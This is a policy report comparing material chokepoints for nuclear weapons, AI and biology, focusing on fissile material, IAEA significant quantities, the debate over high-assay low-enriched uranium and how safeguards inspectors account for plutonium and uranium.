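# Material chokepoints in nuclear, AI and biological projects: fissile material, advanced chips, and why biology has no equivalent

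## What would make a material input a reliable chokepoint?

A chokepoint is an input or production step that a project needs and that someone else can monitor or withhold. Outsiders trying to stop a dangerous project can sometimes see its supplies, though rarely its plans. Nuclear arms control relies heavily on one chokepoint, because every nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium of a special grade, and inspectors can count both. People who worry about other technologies have looked for an equivalent. In artificial intelligence the usual candidate is the advanced chip, and in biology it is made-to-order DNA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, some of which treat the chip supply chain much as arms controllers treat bomb material. Whether that comparison holds depends on what made the nuclear chokepoint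 work.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear explosives had turned out to be easy to make. He starts on 12 September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Physicists later learned that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines an "easy nukes" world in which a metal object, some glass and a battery are enough.

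Secrecy fails in this world, he argues, because other physicists would have the same idea, and a ban on nuclear physics would set a lot of expelled students guessing at the reason for it. That leaves the materials. Nobody could get rid of metal. A government could ban glass production and seize batteries, but pieces of glass would lie around the landscape for a long time and some people would hide what they had. Bostrom pictures informant networks, police raids on private homes and execution on the spot for possession, and he calls this the optimistic scenario. (He goes on to argue that a world able to cope with any such discovery would need surveillance on a global scale.)

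The glass, metal and battery in this story are all necessary, but none of them is a reliable chokepoint because everyone already owns them.

In another version of the story, assembly is still trivial, but only a large factory can make the metal. That world is still far worse than ours, since any group that got hold of a few kilograms would have a weapon, but there are only a few factories to guard and a stock of metal to count. Difficult assembly and scarce material are separate barriers to building real nuclear weapons, and only the scarce material gives outsiders something to measure.

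### The three inputs

Fissile material can sustain an explosive chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. In practice it is mainly highly enriched uranium (HEU) and separated plutonium. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which cannot sustain such a reaction, and only about 0.7% uranium-235, which can. Enrichment, now done mostly in long chains of centrifuges, raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5%, and uranium counts as highly enriched at 20% or more. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Reactors create it from uranium-238, and reprocessing separates it from the spent fuel. Reprocessing has a civilian use, contrary to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), which describes both reprocessing and enrichment to bomb grade as having no peaceful purpose. France reprocesses spent fuel to put the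 plutonium back into reactors, so part of the material that most needs watching moves through a civilian industry.

An advanced AI chip is a leading-edge processor built for training and running large AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip that began in video games. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its outputs fit a huge body of examples. The amount of calculation this takes is the model's training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one a single sum or multiplication. Chips supply compute over time, roughly as

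C = n × r × u × t

where n is the number of chips, r the peak speed of each, u the fraction of that speed a real job achieves, and t the running time. Take a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, working at 40% of it for 90 days. It performs about 3 × 10^21 operations, and ten thousand such chips perform about 3 × 10^25. The formula also shows something odd about chips as a material input, which is that a project with half as many can, within limits, run for twice as long. Half the fissile material for a bomb does not become a bomb by waiting.

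DNA synthesis means making DNA of a chosen sequence chemically or with enzymes, instead of copying it from an organism. A laboratory that wants a particular gene usually sends the sequence to a commercial provider and receives the DNA by post, though it can also make the DNA itself with a benchtop synthesizer. A provider can check the order and the customer before filling it, which is called synthesis screening. Synthesis is an attractive control point because it turns a sequence on a computer into a physical substance. But living things copy their own DNA, so the amount a provider ships does not limit the amount that exists a month later.

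### Four tests

None of these fields has a standard test for a reliable chokepoint. The four tests below were devised for this report to compare the three inputs.

- Necessity: no known route to the dangerous result avoids the input.
- Minimum quantity: the least amount that the best known method needs does not shrink towards zero as the project gets smaller.
- Scarcity: few sites can make the input.
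- Trackability: a monitor would notice the loss of the minimum quantity.

Trackability has a compact form. Write m* for the minimum quantity and d for the smallest loss that a monitor can detect. Then the test is

m* > d

If the best known method needs 5 kilograms of a material and the monitor can detect a loss of 1 kilogram, anyone who diverts enough must take five times the detectable amount. If the method needs only 5 grams, the same monitor would miss the diversion. An irreducible chokepoint is a material that every known method requires and whose m* stays large enough to detect, however small the project.

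Someone could take a tenth of m* from each of ten sites, or a little every week for a year, so d has to describe what the monitor can detect across the whole system and over the whole period. Measurement error also tends to grow with the amount handled. A 1% error is 1 kilogram on 100 kilograms, but 100 kilograms on 10 tonnes. The inequality also covers only losses from stocks that the monitor knows about, so preventing production in a secret factory depends on scarcity. Someone may notice a factory that takes thousands of people and a large site to build, but probably not one that fits in a garage.

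Both m* and d can change over time. The value of m* depends on which dangerous result one has in mind and on the best *known* method of achieving it, so a discovery can lower it suddenly. Better instruments lower d. It rises when an industry grows faster than its inspectorate, or when a government denies inspectors access. For nuclear material, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expresses m* as fixed planning figures, called "significant quantities". A monitor of AI chips can't rely on fixed figures in this way, because the amount of compute needed for a given ability has changed a great deal within a few years.

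Passing the four tests is a matter of degree, and the standard rises with the harm that one successful project could do, because a monitor can then miss fewer projects. Bostrom compares two cases. In the first, five semi-skilled people could, with a year's work, produce one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, and he thinks most cities might well escape. In the second, the same five people could in a year produce a biological agent able to kill billions from a single release, and civilization would probably not last more than a few years. A monitor that caught nine projects in ten would be very useful in the nuclear case but almost useless in the biological one.

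### Necessity from physics, engineering and law

Klyman and Piliero compare the nuclear and AI inputs, saying that there are no bombs without enrichment or reprocessing and no advanced AI models without advanced chips. Both claims fairly describe current practice, but they would fail under very different conditions.

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material because other materials cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Better engineering can perhaps reduce the amount needed, but it cannot remove the requirement.

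Advanced chips are necessary because of the present state of engineering. Any processor can add and multiply, so an old one could in principle carry out the same training run, but it would take so long and use so much electricity that it is impractical today. The time and cost fall when someone finds a more efficient training method or when last year's best chip becomes ordinary. Whether advanced chips are necessary therefore needs periodic rechecking, and an assessment from 2023 may not hold in 2026.

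A law can also make an input necessary where physics does not, by closing off the alternatives. Bostrom, for example, suggests that society could have a small number of closely monitored providers supply DNA as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine. Chemistry doesn't require a laboratory to go through a provider, but such a law would, and the providers would become a chokepoint. People unwilling to obey the law would be constrained only as far as police and customs could enforce it, and a single country that didn't adopt it would give people elsewhere a way around it.

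Most real controls combine physics, engineering and law. Physics makes fissile material necessary for a nuclear weapon, the difficulty of enrichment and reprocessing keeps it scarce, and treaties let inspectors into the plants. A much cheaper way to enrich uranium would end that scarcity, but a weapon would still require fissile material.

### Chemical weapons as a practice case

Chemical weapons are a good case for trying out the tests because they fall somewhere between fissile material and Bostrom's glass. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and with 193 member states, bans them completely, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance. Article II defines the weapons by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts as one unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities consistent with that purpose.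 The same rule applies to precursors, which include any reactant used at any stage in producing a toxic chemical "by whatever method".

No inspectorate could track every chemical this covers, so the Convention uses three lists, called schedules, for verification. Under the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the schedules identify chemicals subject to declarations and inspections, but do not define what a chemical weapon is. The guidelines for assigning chemicals to them come close to a scarcity test. One consideration for Schedule 1 is that a chemical has little or no peaceful use. For Schedule 2, one is that industry does not make the chemical in large commercial quantities, and for Schedule 3, that industry may make it in such quantities.

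Tracking then relies on declarations and inspections. In Britain, a site must declare in advance if it will produce more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the year, according to the national authority's guidance (UKNA, *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals*, 2025). The rules for Schedule 1 are far tighter. The OPCW (2025) counted 200 industry inspections in 2024: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 42 at Schedule 2, 10 at Schedule 3, and 137 at other chemical plants. Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, in its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, welcomed a return to 241 such inspections in the revised budget for 2027. Here d depends partly on the inspection budget.

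Precursors can be tracked, up to a point, but any one of them may not be necessary. Controlling a precursor blocks only the synthesis routes that use it, and there are often others. Costanzi (2023), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think*, notes that the schedules also still omit some precursors and some of the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. Member states first amended the lists in 2019, the year after attackers used a Novichok against the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in England. Costanzi proposes listing whole families of related chemicals, so that the schedules cover those nobody has made yet. But families can be too broad, and inspectors already spend time at textile plants whose flame retardants belong to a listed family but appear to have no role in making nerve agents.

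The minimum quantity, m*, depends on the aim. Syria declared more than 1,300 tonnes of agents and precursors when it joined the Convention in 2013. The Novichok used in the Skripal attack fitted in a perfume bottle, and what remained in the bottle later killed Dawn Sturgess. The m* for an arsenal is well above what a working inspectorate should miss, but the m* for an assassination is so far below it that no plausible improvement in declarations would close the gap.

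Some chemicals are too widely used to be kept scarce. Most of the attacks in Syria after 2013 used chlorine, which the country could still obtain because it has ordinary uses such as water treatment. Costanzi nonetheless counts Syria as a success for the treaty, citing figures from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin that show 1,444 deaths in 38 chemical attacks before Syria joined and 517 deaths in 311 attacks afterwards, up to 2019. The drop is real, but it depends on a single event, the sarin attack on Ghouta in August 2013, which killed at least 1,200 people and by some counts over 1,400. The smaller attacks may have been no deadlier before Syria joined than after. Fear of American air strikes may also explain some of the change. Still, through at least 2019, no later attack killed on the scale of Ghouta, which had required a nerve agent and rockets to deliver it.

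## Why does every nuclear explosive need fissile material?

Attackers in Syria could switch from sarin to chlorine, but someone who wants a nuclear explosion has no substitute for fissile material. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021) gives the usual statement of this requirement, that nuclear weapons need certain isotopes of uranium or plutonium to sustain an explosive chain reaction. (Isotopes of an element differ only in their number of neutrons.) A weapon also needs a minimum amount of this material, and both requirements follow from what happens to neutrons inside a lump of metal.

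### Chain reactions and critical mass

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the split releases energy and, on average, between two and three new neutrons. Some of these split further nuclei. Other nuclei absorb some of them without splitting, and the rest escape through the surface of the metal. Write k for the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. A sample that starts with N₀ fissions will have, after g generations, about

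N = N₀ × k^g

Over a hundred generations, a million fissions shrink to about 27 if k is 0.9 but grow to about 14 billion if it is 1.1. In an explosion, the whole process takes far less than a thousandth of a second.

The size of the sample matters because fissions happen throughout its volume, while neutrons escape only through its surface. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. The critical mass is the amount at which k reaches 1. In any smaller amount, each generation has fewer fissions than the one before, and the reaction dies out however it began. The critical mass of uranium or plutonium depends on the isotopes present and the physical conditions.

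Ordinary explosives have no such threshold. A gram of TNT makes a small explosion, but a gram of plutonium makes no nuclear explosion. Even a small nuclear weapons project therefore needs a minimum amount of fissile material, whereas a small chemical weapons project may need only as much nerve agent as fits in a perfume bottle.

The same account explains why no quantity of natural uranium will produce a nuclear explosion. The IAEA calls an isotope "fissile" if neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split it. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are fissile. Uranium-238, the common isotope, splits only when a fast neutron hits it. Neutrons lose energy as they collide with nuclei, so most soon become too slow to split uranium-238, which absorbs many of them instead. A larger lump doesn't help, because these losses happen inside the metal.

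Power reactors sustain a chain reaction in fuel with only 3 to 5% uranium-235, and some run on natural uranium. They do this by slowing the neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium-235, but the resulting reaction grows far too slowly for a nuclear explosion. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Science* for tighter limits on more enriched fuels, accept that ordinary reactor fuel cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. They credit this with keeping governments and terrorists from using commercial fuel directly in weapons.

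A radiological device, or "dirty bomb", uses a conventional explosive to scatter radioactive material, without a chain reaction or nuclear blast. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), the contamination can spread over a few blocks or even miles, raising cancer risks and requiring an expensive clean-up. The device needs no fissile material, and hospitals and factories hold other radioactive sources. Fissile material is therefore a chokepoint for nuclear explosives, which can destroy a city, but controls on plutonium and enriched uranium do little to prevent dirty bombs.

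### Significant quantities

Inspectors base their plans on the IAEA's "significant quantities". The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines one as roughly the amount of a material with which inspectors can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
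| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The first three rows are what the IAEA calls direct-use material, which could be used in a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or conversion into another element in a reactor. The last two are indirect-use material. The figures for enriched uranium count only the uranium-235, so 25 kilograms corresponds to about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90% enrichment and 125 kilograms at 20%. The plutonium figure is the same whether the material came from a weapons programme or a power station. The only exemption is for plutonium that is at least 80% plutonium-238, an isotope whose heat powers some space probes.

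Ten tonnes of natural uranium, at 0.711% uranium-235 by weight, hold

10,000 kg × 0.00711 ≈ 71 kg

of uranium-235. That is nearly three times the 25 kilograms in the row for highly enriched uranium, and yet the ten tonnes cannot explode, because each atom of uranium-235 sits among about 140 atoms of uranium-238. What the project lacks is concentration.

Uranium is plentiful. Almost all soil, rock and water contains traces of it, and mines sell it by the thousand tonnes. Investing News Network's *US Faces Dilemma Over Iran’s Buried Enriched Uranium* reports that Niger's military government has roughly 1,000 tonnes from a French-operated mine stored at a base in the capital, and that Islamic State fighters attacked the base early in 2026. If that is all natural uranium, it comes to about a hundred significant quantities. The stockpile is a security problem, but neither Niger nor the attackers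 could make a weapon from it without an industry that Niger does not have. Governments worry far more about the roughly 440 kilograms that Iran had enriched to as much as 60%.

Turning ore into usable material requires either enrichment, or a reactor and reprocessing. Enrichment is hard because uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically almost identical and differ only slightly in mass. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls this the main barrier to making uranium suitable for weapons. Reprocessing is easier because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but the spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. Both routes need specialised plants, which are much scarcer than ore.

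Large enrichment plants are also visible. Zhang (2026), in *China to operate two more large enrichment plants*, uses satellite images to follow a new centrifuge plant at Lanzhou from the start of construction, around October 2024, to its apparent completion in February 2026, months before he expects it to start operating. But China built this large plant in the open, so the case is weak evidence that a small, hidden plant would be found. Centrifuge plants take up much less space and power than the gaseous diffusion plants they replaced, and newer methods such as laser enrichment may need even less. These changes make enrichment plants harder to find, but they don't remove the weapon's need for fissile material.

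### How many kilograms?

The IAEA warns that significant quantities "should not be confused with critical masses". A critical mass is a physical property of a given piece of material under given conditions, while a significant quantity is a planning figure that includes an allowance for material a builder would unavoidably lose in converting it and making the parts.

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, traces these numerical estimates to 1977, when an advisory group of safeguards experts gave them to the IAEA to help it plan inspections. The group described them as provisional guidelines, and the IAEA accepted them as such. They are still in use nearly fifty years later.

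People have since read more into the IAEA's significant quantities than the agency's definition supports. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) argues that a significant quantity is neither the amount that would make roughly one Nagasaki-type weapon nor the minimum needed to build any device, though both descriptions are common. He points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it starts from different assumptions about the adversary.

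Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed a much larger cut in 1995. They wanted to reduce the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold, to around 1 kilogram and 3 kilograms. Cochran made the case again in 2005, calling the IAEA's values neither technically valid nor defensible.

This disagreement is partly about who the builder is. The amount needed depends on the enrichment, the sophistication of the design and the intended size of the explosion, so an estimate for an experienced weapons laboratory will be lower than one for a government making its first device. The IAEA's 8 kilograms may be reasonable for the government but too high for the laboratory. But the IAEA's definition refers to an amount from which the possibility of making an explosive cannot be excluded. Read strictly, that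 means the figure should be based on the most capable builder that inspectors might plausibly face.

The choice of number matters in practice because the IAEA uses it both as the minimum quantity, m*, and as the target for d, the smallest loss that a monitor can detect. At a given plant, inspectors aim to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more during the accounting period. If a builder needs only 4 kilograms of plutonium, and the inspectors can detect a loss of 8 kilograms but nothing smaller, they can meet their goal and still miss enough material for a bomb. Moore calls this an arguable "hole" in the system.

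Lowering the figure would close the gap but require more frequent inspections. A plant that accumulates material at a steady rate reaches half the quantity in half the time, and Moore estimates that cutting the plutonium figure from 8 to 4 kilograms would require inspections about twice as often. By the same rule of thumb, the eightfold cut would require them about eight times as often. Moore describes the IAEA as chronically underfunded and any change to the figures as politically charged among its member states. The figures have stayed in place since 1977, but given these obstacles, that is weak evidence that they are right.

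All sides still put the minimum in kilograms, even for a skilled builder. The highest and lowest figures for plutonium differ by a factor of eight, but even the lowest is enough to weigh and record.

### Other materials, and fusion alone

Several materials besides uranium-235 and plutonium might seem to offer a way round the chokepoint.

Uranium-233, a third fissile material, is the most straightforward case. It does not occur naturally in useful amounts, but a reactor can make it from thorium, a fairly common metal. The IAEA already counts it as direct-use material, with the same 8-kilogram figure as plutonium, and also counts thorium, with a figure of 20 tonnes. A project using uranium-233 would still need a reactor and a plant to separate the product.

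Two less familiar elements, neptunium and americium, build up in reactor fuel, and americium also forms as one isotope of plutonium decays. The IAEA's glossary describes americium isotopes as fissionable, meaning that neutrons can split them, and as possibly usable in a nuclear explosive. It also notes that both elements have been called "alternative nuclear materials". The IAEA's Statute does not list either as a special fissionable material, although the agency's Board of Governors can add to the list. Instead, following Board papers of 1998 and 1999 on the two elements' proliferation potential, the IAEA runs a separate monitoring scheme with the states concerned. It collects information on separated neptunium and americium and checks that the plants able to separate them are operating as declared. The table of significant quantities has no entry for either element.

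Neptunium and americium complicate the claim that every nuclear explosive needs fissile material. An explosive made from a merely fissionable material would be a counterexample if "fissile" has the physicists' narrow meaning, that slow neutrons can split the material, but not under the broader meaning used here, that the material can sustain an explosive chain reaction. For monitoring, the definition matters less than where the material comes from. Both elements come from reactors and the plants that process spent fuel, which inspectors already watch because of plutonium. A government that separated them would pass through the same chokepoint, though under lighter rules.

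A pure-fusion explosive would be an exception. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, such as those of hydrogen, and in principle needs no fissile material. But it requires extreme heat and pressure, which existing thermonuclear weapons get from a fission explosion, so hydrogen bombs still need fissile material. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a weapon that works by fusion alone. The US Department of Energy has declassified the fact that it once invested substantially in the idea and that no credible design resulted.

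Laboratories can produce fusion without a fission explosion. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a small fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it, but the lasers fill a building the size of three football fields, which is a long way from a weapon. Still, fissile material is an irreducible chokepoint only in the sense that no known method avoids it. A working pure-fusion explosive would remove the need for it, which no improvement to fission weapons could do.

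### Uranium just under 20%

There is no sharp enrichment level at which uranium becomes usable in a weapon, though many people treat the 20% line for highly enriched uranium as one. As the share of uranium-235 rises, the amount of uranium needed falls from impossible to impractical to manageable. The 20% threshold is also a significant waypoint on the path to weapon-grade uranium, which is typically above 90%, according to Brown and Glaser's *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*.

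The question has become urgent because of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains 10 to 20% uranium-235. Designers of many small and advanced reactors want it, usually enriched to 19.75%, because a higher share of uranium-235 eases almost every constraint on a compact design.

Kemp and colleagues, who include the weapons physicist Richard Garwin, argue that the 20% line was never safe. In their account, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory studied the risk in 1954, when the United States was planning to export research reactors. The US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that uranium enriched below 10% could not be used in weapons in any quantity, but that uranium between 10 and 20% could be if there was enough of it. It still allowed exports up to 20%, on condition that the amounts stayed small. Later American security rules dropped the condition and exempted any quantity below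 20%. The reason is unclear because the details remain classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the exemption seemed harmless at the time because only research reactors used such uranium, and few held enough to matter. Regulators also expected plutonium-fuelled reactors to become common, which would have made the extra risk look small by comparison. In 1984 Carson Mark, who had headed weapons design at Los Alamos for decades, told Congress that uranium was usable in weapons down to 10%.

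Using open sources, Kemp and colleagues estimate that the lowest practical enrichment for a weapon is about 12%, and that a weapon made with 19.75% uranium would take between several hundred kilograms and a tonne, much more than one made with highly enriched uranium. But the US government was funding more than ten reactor concepts whose cores would hold from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms, so a single reactor might contain enough for a weapon. Kemp and colleagues asked for a new review by the weapons laboratories. They also suggested limiting power-reactor fuel to 10 or 12% enrichment, or guarding larger stocks of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) as strictly as highly enriched uranium.

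The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents more than 10,000 nuclear professionals, replied in an open letter to *Science*. In a press release, it called making an explosive from HALEU highly complex, "even impossible for certain fuel types", and described the proposal that the United States redefine the limit unilaterally as ill considered. Kemp and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the US National Academies because it recommended a similar review, while the society cites the same report because it considers a predetermined 10 to 12% limit contrary to it. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the *Science* argument unconvincing in several respects. They think the limit should be set by weighing risks against benefits, and that a lower one would do real damage to reactor technology.

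These objections are mostly about difficulty and cost, so they don't rule out the physical possibility. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, reports that public documents from the US national laboratories describe direct use of HALEU in weapons as impractical but not impossible. That seems a fair summary of what outsiders can establish. The data that would settle how impractical it is are classified, so both camps have asked the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons complex, for an evaluation. Hruby (2025), in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, replied as head of the agency that it regularly evaluated the risks and was finalising plans to commission a National Academies report. There is no public sign of that report as of early October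 2026.

The IAEA defines one significant quantity of uranium enriched below 20% as 75 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 380 kilograms of HALEU at 19.75%, which is within the range that Kemp and colleagues give for a weapon. They differ more on time. The IAEA estimates that turning low-enriched uranium into finished weapon components takes 3 to 12 months, because it assumes further enrichment first, compared with 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium already in metal form. If HALEU can be used directly, the longer estimate is much too long, and Kemp and colleagues warn that countries with large stocks of it could be only days from a bomb.

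Further enrichment is also a concern, regardless of who is right about direct use. Cochran calculated that 375 kilograms of 20% uranium, one significant quantity on the low-enriched scale, would yield about 80 kilograms at 93.5%, or roughly three significant quantities on the highly enriched scale. The 75-kilogram figure applies to everything from depleted uranium to uranium just below the highly enriched category, and it is least strict at the top of that range.

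Rules for guarding the material against theft have a similar gap. In both the American and international schemes, the strictest rules, Category I, apply to material such as plutonium and highly enriched uranium, but not to HALEU, however much a site holds. Category I security is meant to prevent theft, rather than detect it early as Category II is. Lyman proposes that Category I should begin at about 20 kilograms of uranium-235 in HALEU, or roughly 100 kilograms of the fuel at 19.75%. This is a security threshold, not an estimate of how much material a weapon needs. The international Category I threshold for highly enriched uranium, for example, is 5 kilograms of uranium-235, well below a significant quantity.

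The HALEU trade is growing. In May 2026, the NNSA moved 1.7 tonnes of HALEU from Japan to the United States (Salem, *NNSA completes largest international HALEU shipment*, 2026). In July, the US government made a third round of HALEU allocations, to support a nuclear-powered NASA mission to Mars and a small reactor for the US Air Force (World Nuclear News, *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations*, 2026). But *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that estimates of demand vary and that supply may fall short in the near term.

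If Kemp and colleagues are right, a weapon still requires a minimum amount of concentrated uranium-235 from an enrichment plant, and more of it than before. But the material would be less scarce, because what now sits mostly in a few laboratories and government stores would become an ordinary commercial fuel, held in more places and in tonne quantities, under rules written when hardly anyone used it.

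## How well can fissile material be tracked?

A growing trade in high-assay uranium would give inspectors more material to follow, at more sites. Their basic method is material accountancy, which means comparing the amount of material in an operator's records with the amount measured. Shops do the same when they take stock, and some proposals for registering AI chips borrow the idea from nuclear safeguards. Nuclear material is harder to audit than chips or shop stock because much of it is liquid, powder or gas, which can't be counted item by item.

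### Material unaccounted for

The operator of a nuclear plant divides the site into areas and measures everything that enters or leaves each one. From time to time, often once a year, it also measures everything inside. It can then calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF) since the last stocktaking:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480. It should end with 220. If the operator finds only 217, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kilograms.

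Someone may have stolen the 3 kilograms of unaccounted-for plutonium, but it could also be stuck inside the pipes or have left in badly measured waste, or it may never have existed because the sender overstated a delivery. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is sometimes negative, meaning that the plant measured more plutonium than its records account for, which gives an idea of how much measurement error the figure can contain.

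A government that wanted a bomb could order its operators to falsify these figures, so IAEA inspectors check them. The inspectors compare the sender's and receiver's records of each shipment, count and weigh a random selection of containers, and take samples for laboratory analysis.

Fissile material can be tracked very well when it is in solid pieces. A fuel assembly for a power reactor has a serial number, and inspectors can check that every assembly is there. Material is much harder to track in reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel in acid and pass the plutonium through a long series of tanks and pipes. Operators calculate the amount of plutonium from the volume of the liquid and its concentration, and both measurements have some error.

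Take a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and suppose that its operator can measure this flow to within 1%. The uncertainty over a year is

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

or ten significant quantities of 8 kilograms. An error of 1% is not a sign of carelessness, since it is about what the IAEA expects at this kind of plant.

Inspectors could reliably detect only losses well above 80 kilograms from the accounts. If 80 kilograms is one standard deviation, a plant that has lost nothing will show an apparent loss of more than 80 kilograms about one year in six. To keep false alarms to no more than 5% of years, inspectors have to set the threshold at about 132 kilograms. A real loss would then have to reach about 263 kilograms to have a 95% chance of crossing it. If the minimum quantity, m*, is the significant quantity, the detectable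 loss, d, is 33 times m*.

The usual reply is that operators can draw up a material balance more than once a year. Measurement error grows with the amount of material handled, so more frequent balances each contain less error.

| Accounting period | Plutonium separated | Error at 1% | Loss with a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| Month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
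| Week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

On these figures, weekly accounts would bring d below one significant quantity. Operators can estimate the material in process at short intervals without emptying the plant, a practice called near-real-time accountancy.

The table is too optimistic, though, because it leaves out the error in measuring the stock inside the plant. If the plant always holds 500 kilograms, which the operator can also measure to within 1%, then the opening and closing stocks each add an error of 5 kilograms, however short the period. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the weekly error becomes

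√(1.5² + 5² + 5²) ≈ 7.2 kg

and the detectable loss rises from 5 kilograms to about 24.

Slow theft is also hard to detect. Someone who took 1 kilogram a week would have 52 kilograms after a year, though no single week's figures would look unusual. Adding up the weekly results helps if the errors are random, since many cancel out, but an instrument that always reads 1% high will still be 1% wrong at the end of the year. Weekly tests with a 5% false-alarm rate also produce two or three false alarms a year at every plant, and someone has to investigate each one.

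Large losses can go unnoticed for months even when nobody is trying to hide them. In April 2005, operators at the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in England, found that a broken pipe had been leaking for months. The leaked solution contained about 160 kilograms of plutonium, or twenty significant quantities, all of which had stayed inside the building in a sealed cell. A discrepancy in the plant's accounts helped to reveal the leak.

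Small discrepancies can remain unexplained for decades. USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* reproduces a 2024 resolution by the IAEA's Board of Governors. The resolution refers to undeclared experiments with uranium metal at a Tehran laboratory between 1995 and 2000. More than twenty years later, the IAEA still could not account for some of the uranium.

### Seals, cameras and inspections

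Measurement error matters less for material that has not moved. An inspector can measure the material in a container once, close the container with a numbered, tamper-evident seal, and point a camera at it. If the seal is intact on the next visit and the images show nobody touching the container, the original measurement is still valid. Inspectors call this unbroken record of the material's location and state "continuity of knowledge".

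Where material is moving, cameras and radiation detectors can cover the exits. Anyone removing plutonium then has to get it past the detectors as well as hide the loss in the accounts. The 80 kilograms of uncertainty in the example therefore does not mean that someone could carry away 80 kilograms unnoticed.

The protection that seals and cameras add is hard to express in kilograms. A broken seal is evidence that somebody opened a container, but not of how much they took. A camera on one door doesn't help if the building has another door that is missing from the drawings, so inspectors also compare the building with its declared design. If a camera fails, they may have to remeasure everything in its view.

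Seals and cameras can give other governments time to react when a government takes its own material, but they cannot stop it, so the interval between checks matters. The IAEA's guidelines normally call for inspectors to verify highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors can do this only if the government lets them in.

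### How much of the world's stock do inspectors see?

Most of the world's weapon-usable material is outside this system. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of arms-control experts, publishes estimates of national stocks. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* gives these totals for the start of 2025:

| Material | World stock | Under international safeguards or monitoring |
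|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | about 1,240 tonnes | about 8 tonnes (0.6%) |
| Separated plutonium | about 570 tonnes | about 165 tonnes (29%) |

The uranium figure excludes fuel that has been in a reactor. The 8 tonnes of safeguarded uranium consist of about 4 tonnes in countries without nuclear weapons and 3.8 tonnes that France has declared civilian. Most of the safeguarded plutonium is also French, and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, inspects both French stocks. Countries without nuclear weapons own another 47 tonnes of the plutonium, nearly all of which belongs to Japan.

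The 165-tonne figure may be too high because it includes about 15 tonnes of Russian weapon-grade plutonium that the United States has the right to monitor under a 1997 agreement. The IPFM thinks American inspections probably no longer take place. Without that material, the share falls to about 26%.

Highly enriched uranium is almost entirely outside international monitoring because nearly all of it belongs to nuclear-armed states, which made most of it for weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. It does not require this of the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. About 1,100 tonnes is in weapons or available for them, and governments keep many of the details secret. Most of the other 140 tonnes, which includes fuel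 for naval and research reactors and American material waiting for dilution, is also outside safeguards.

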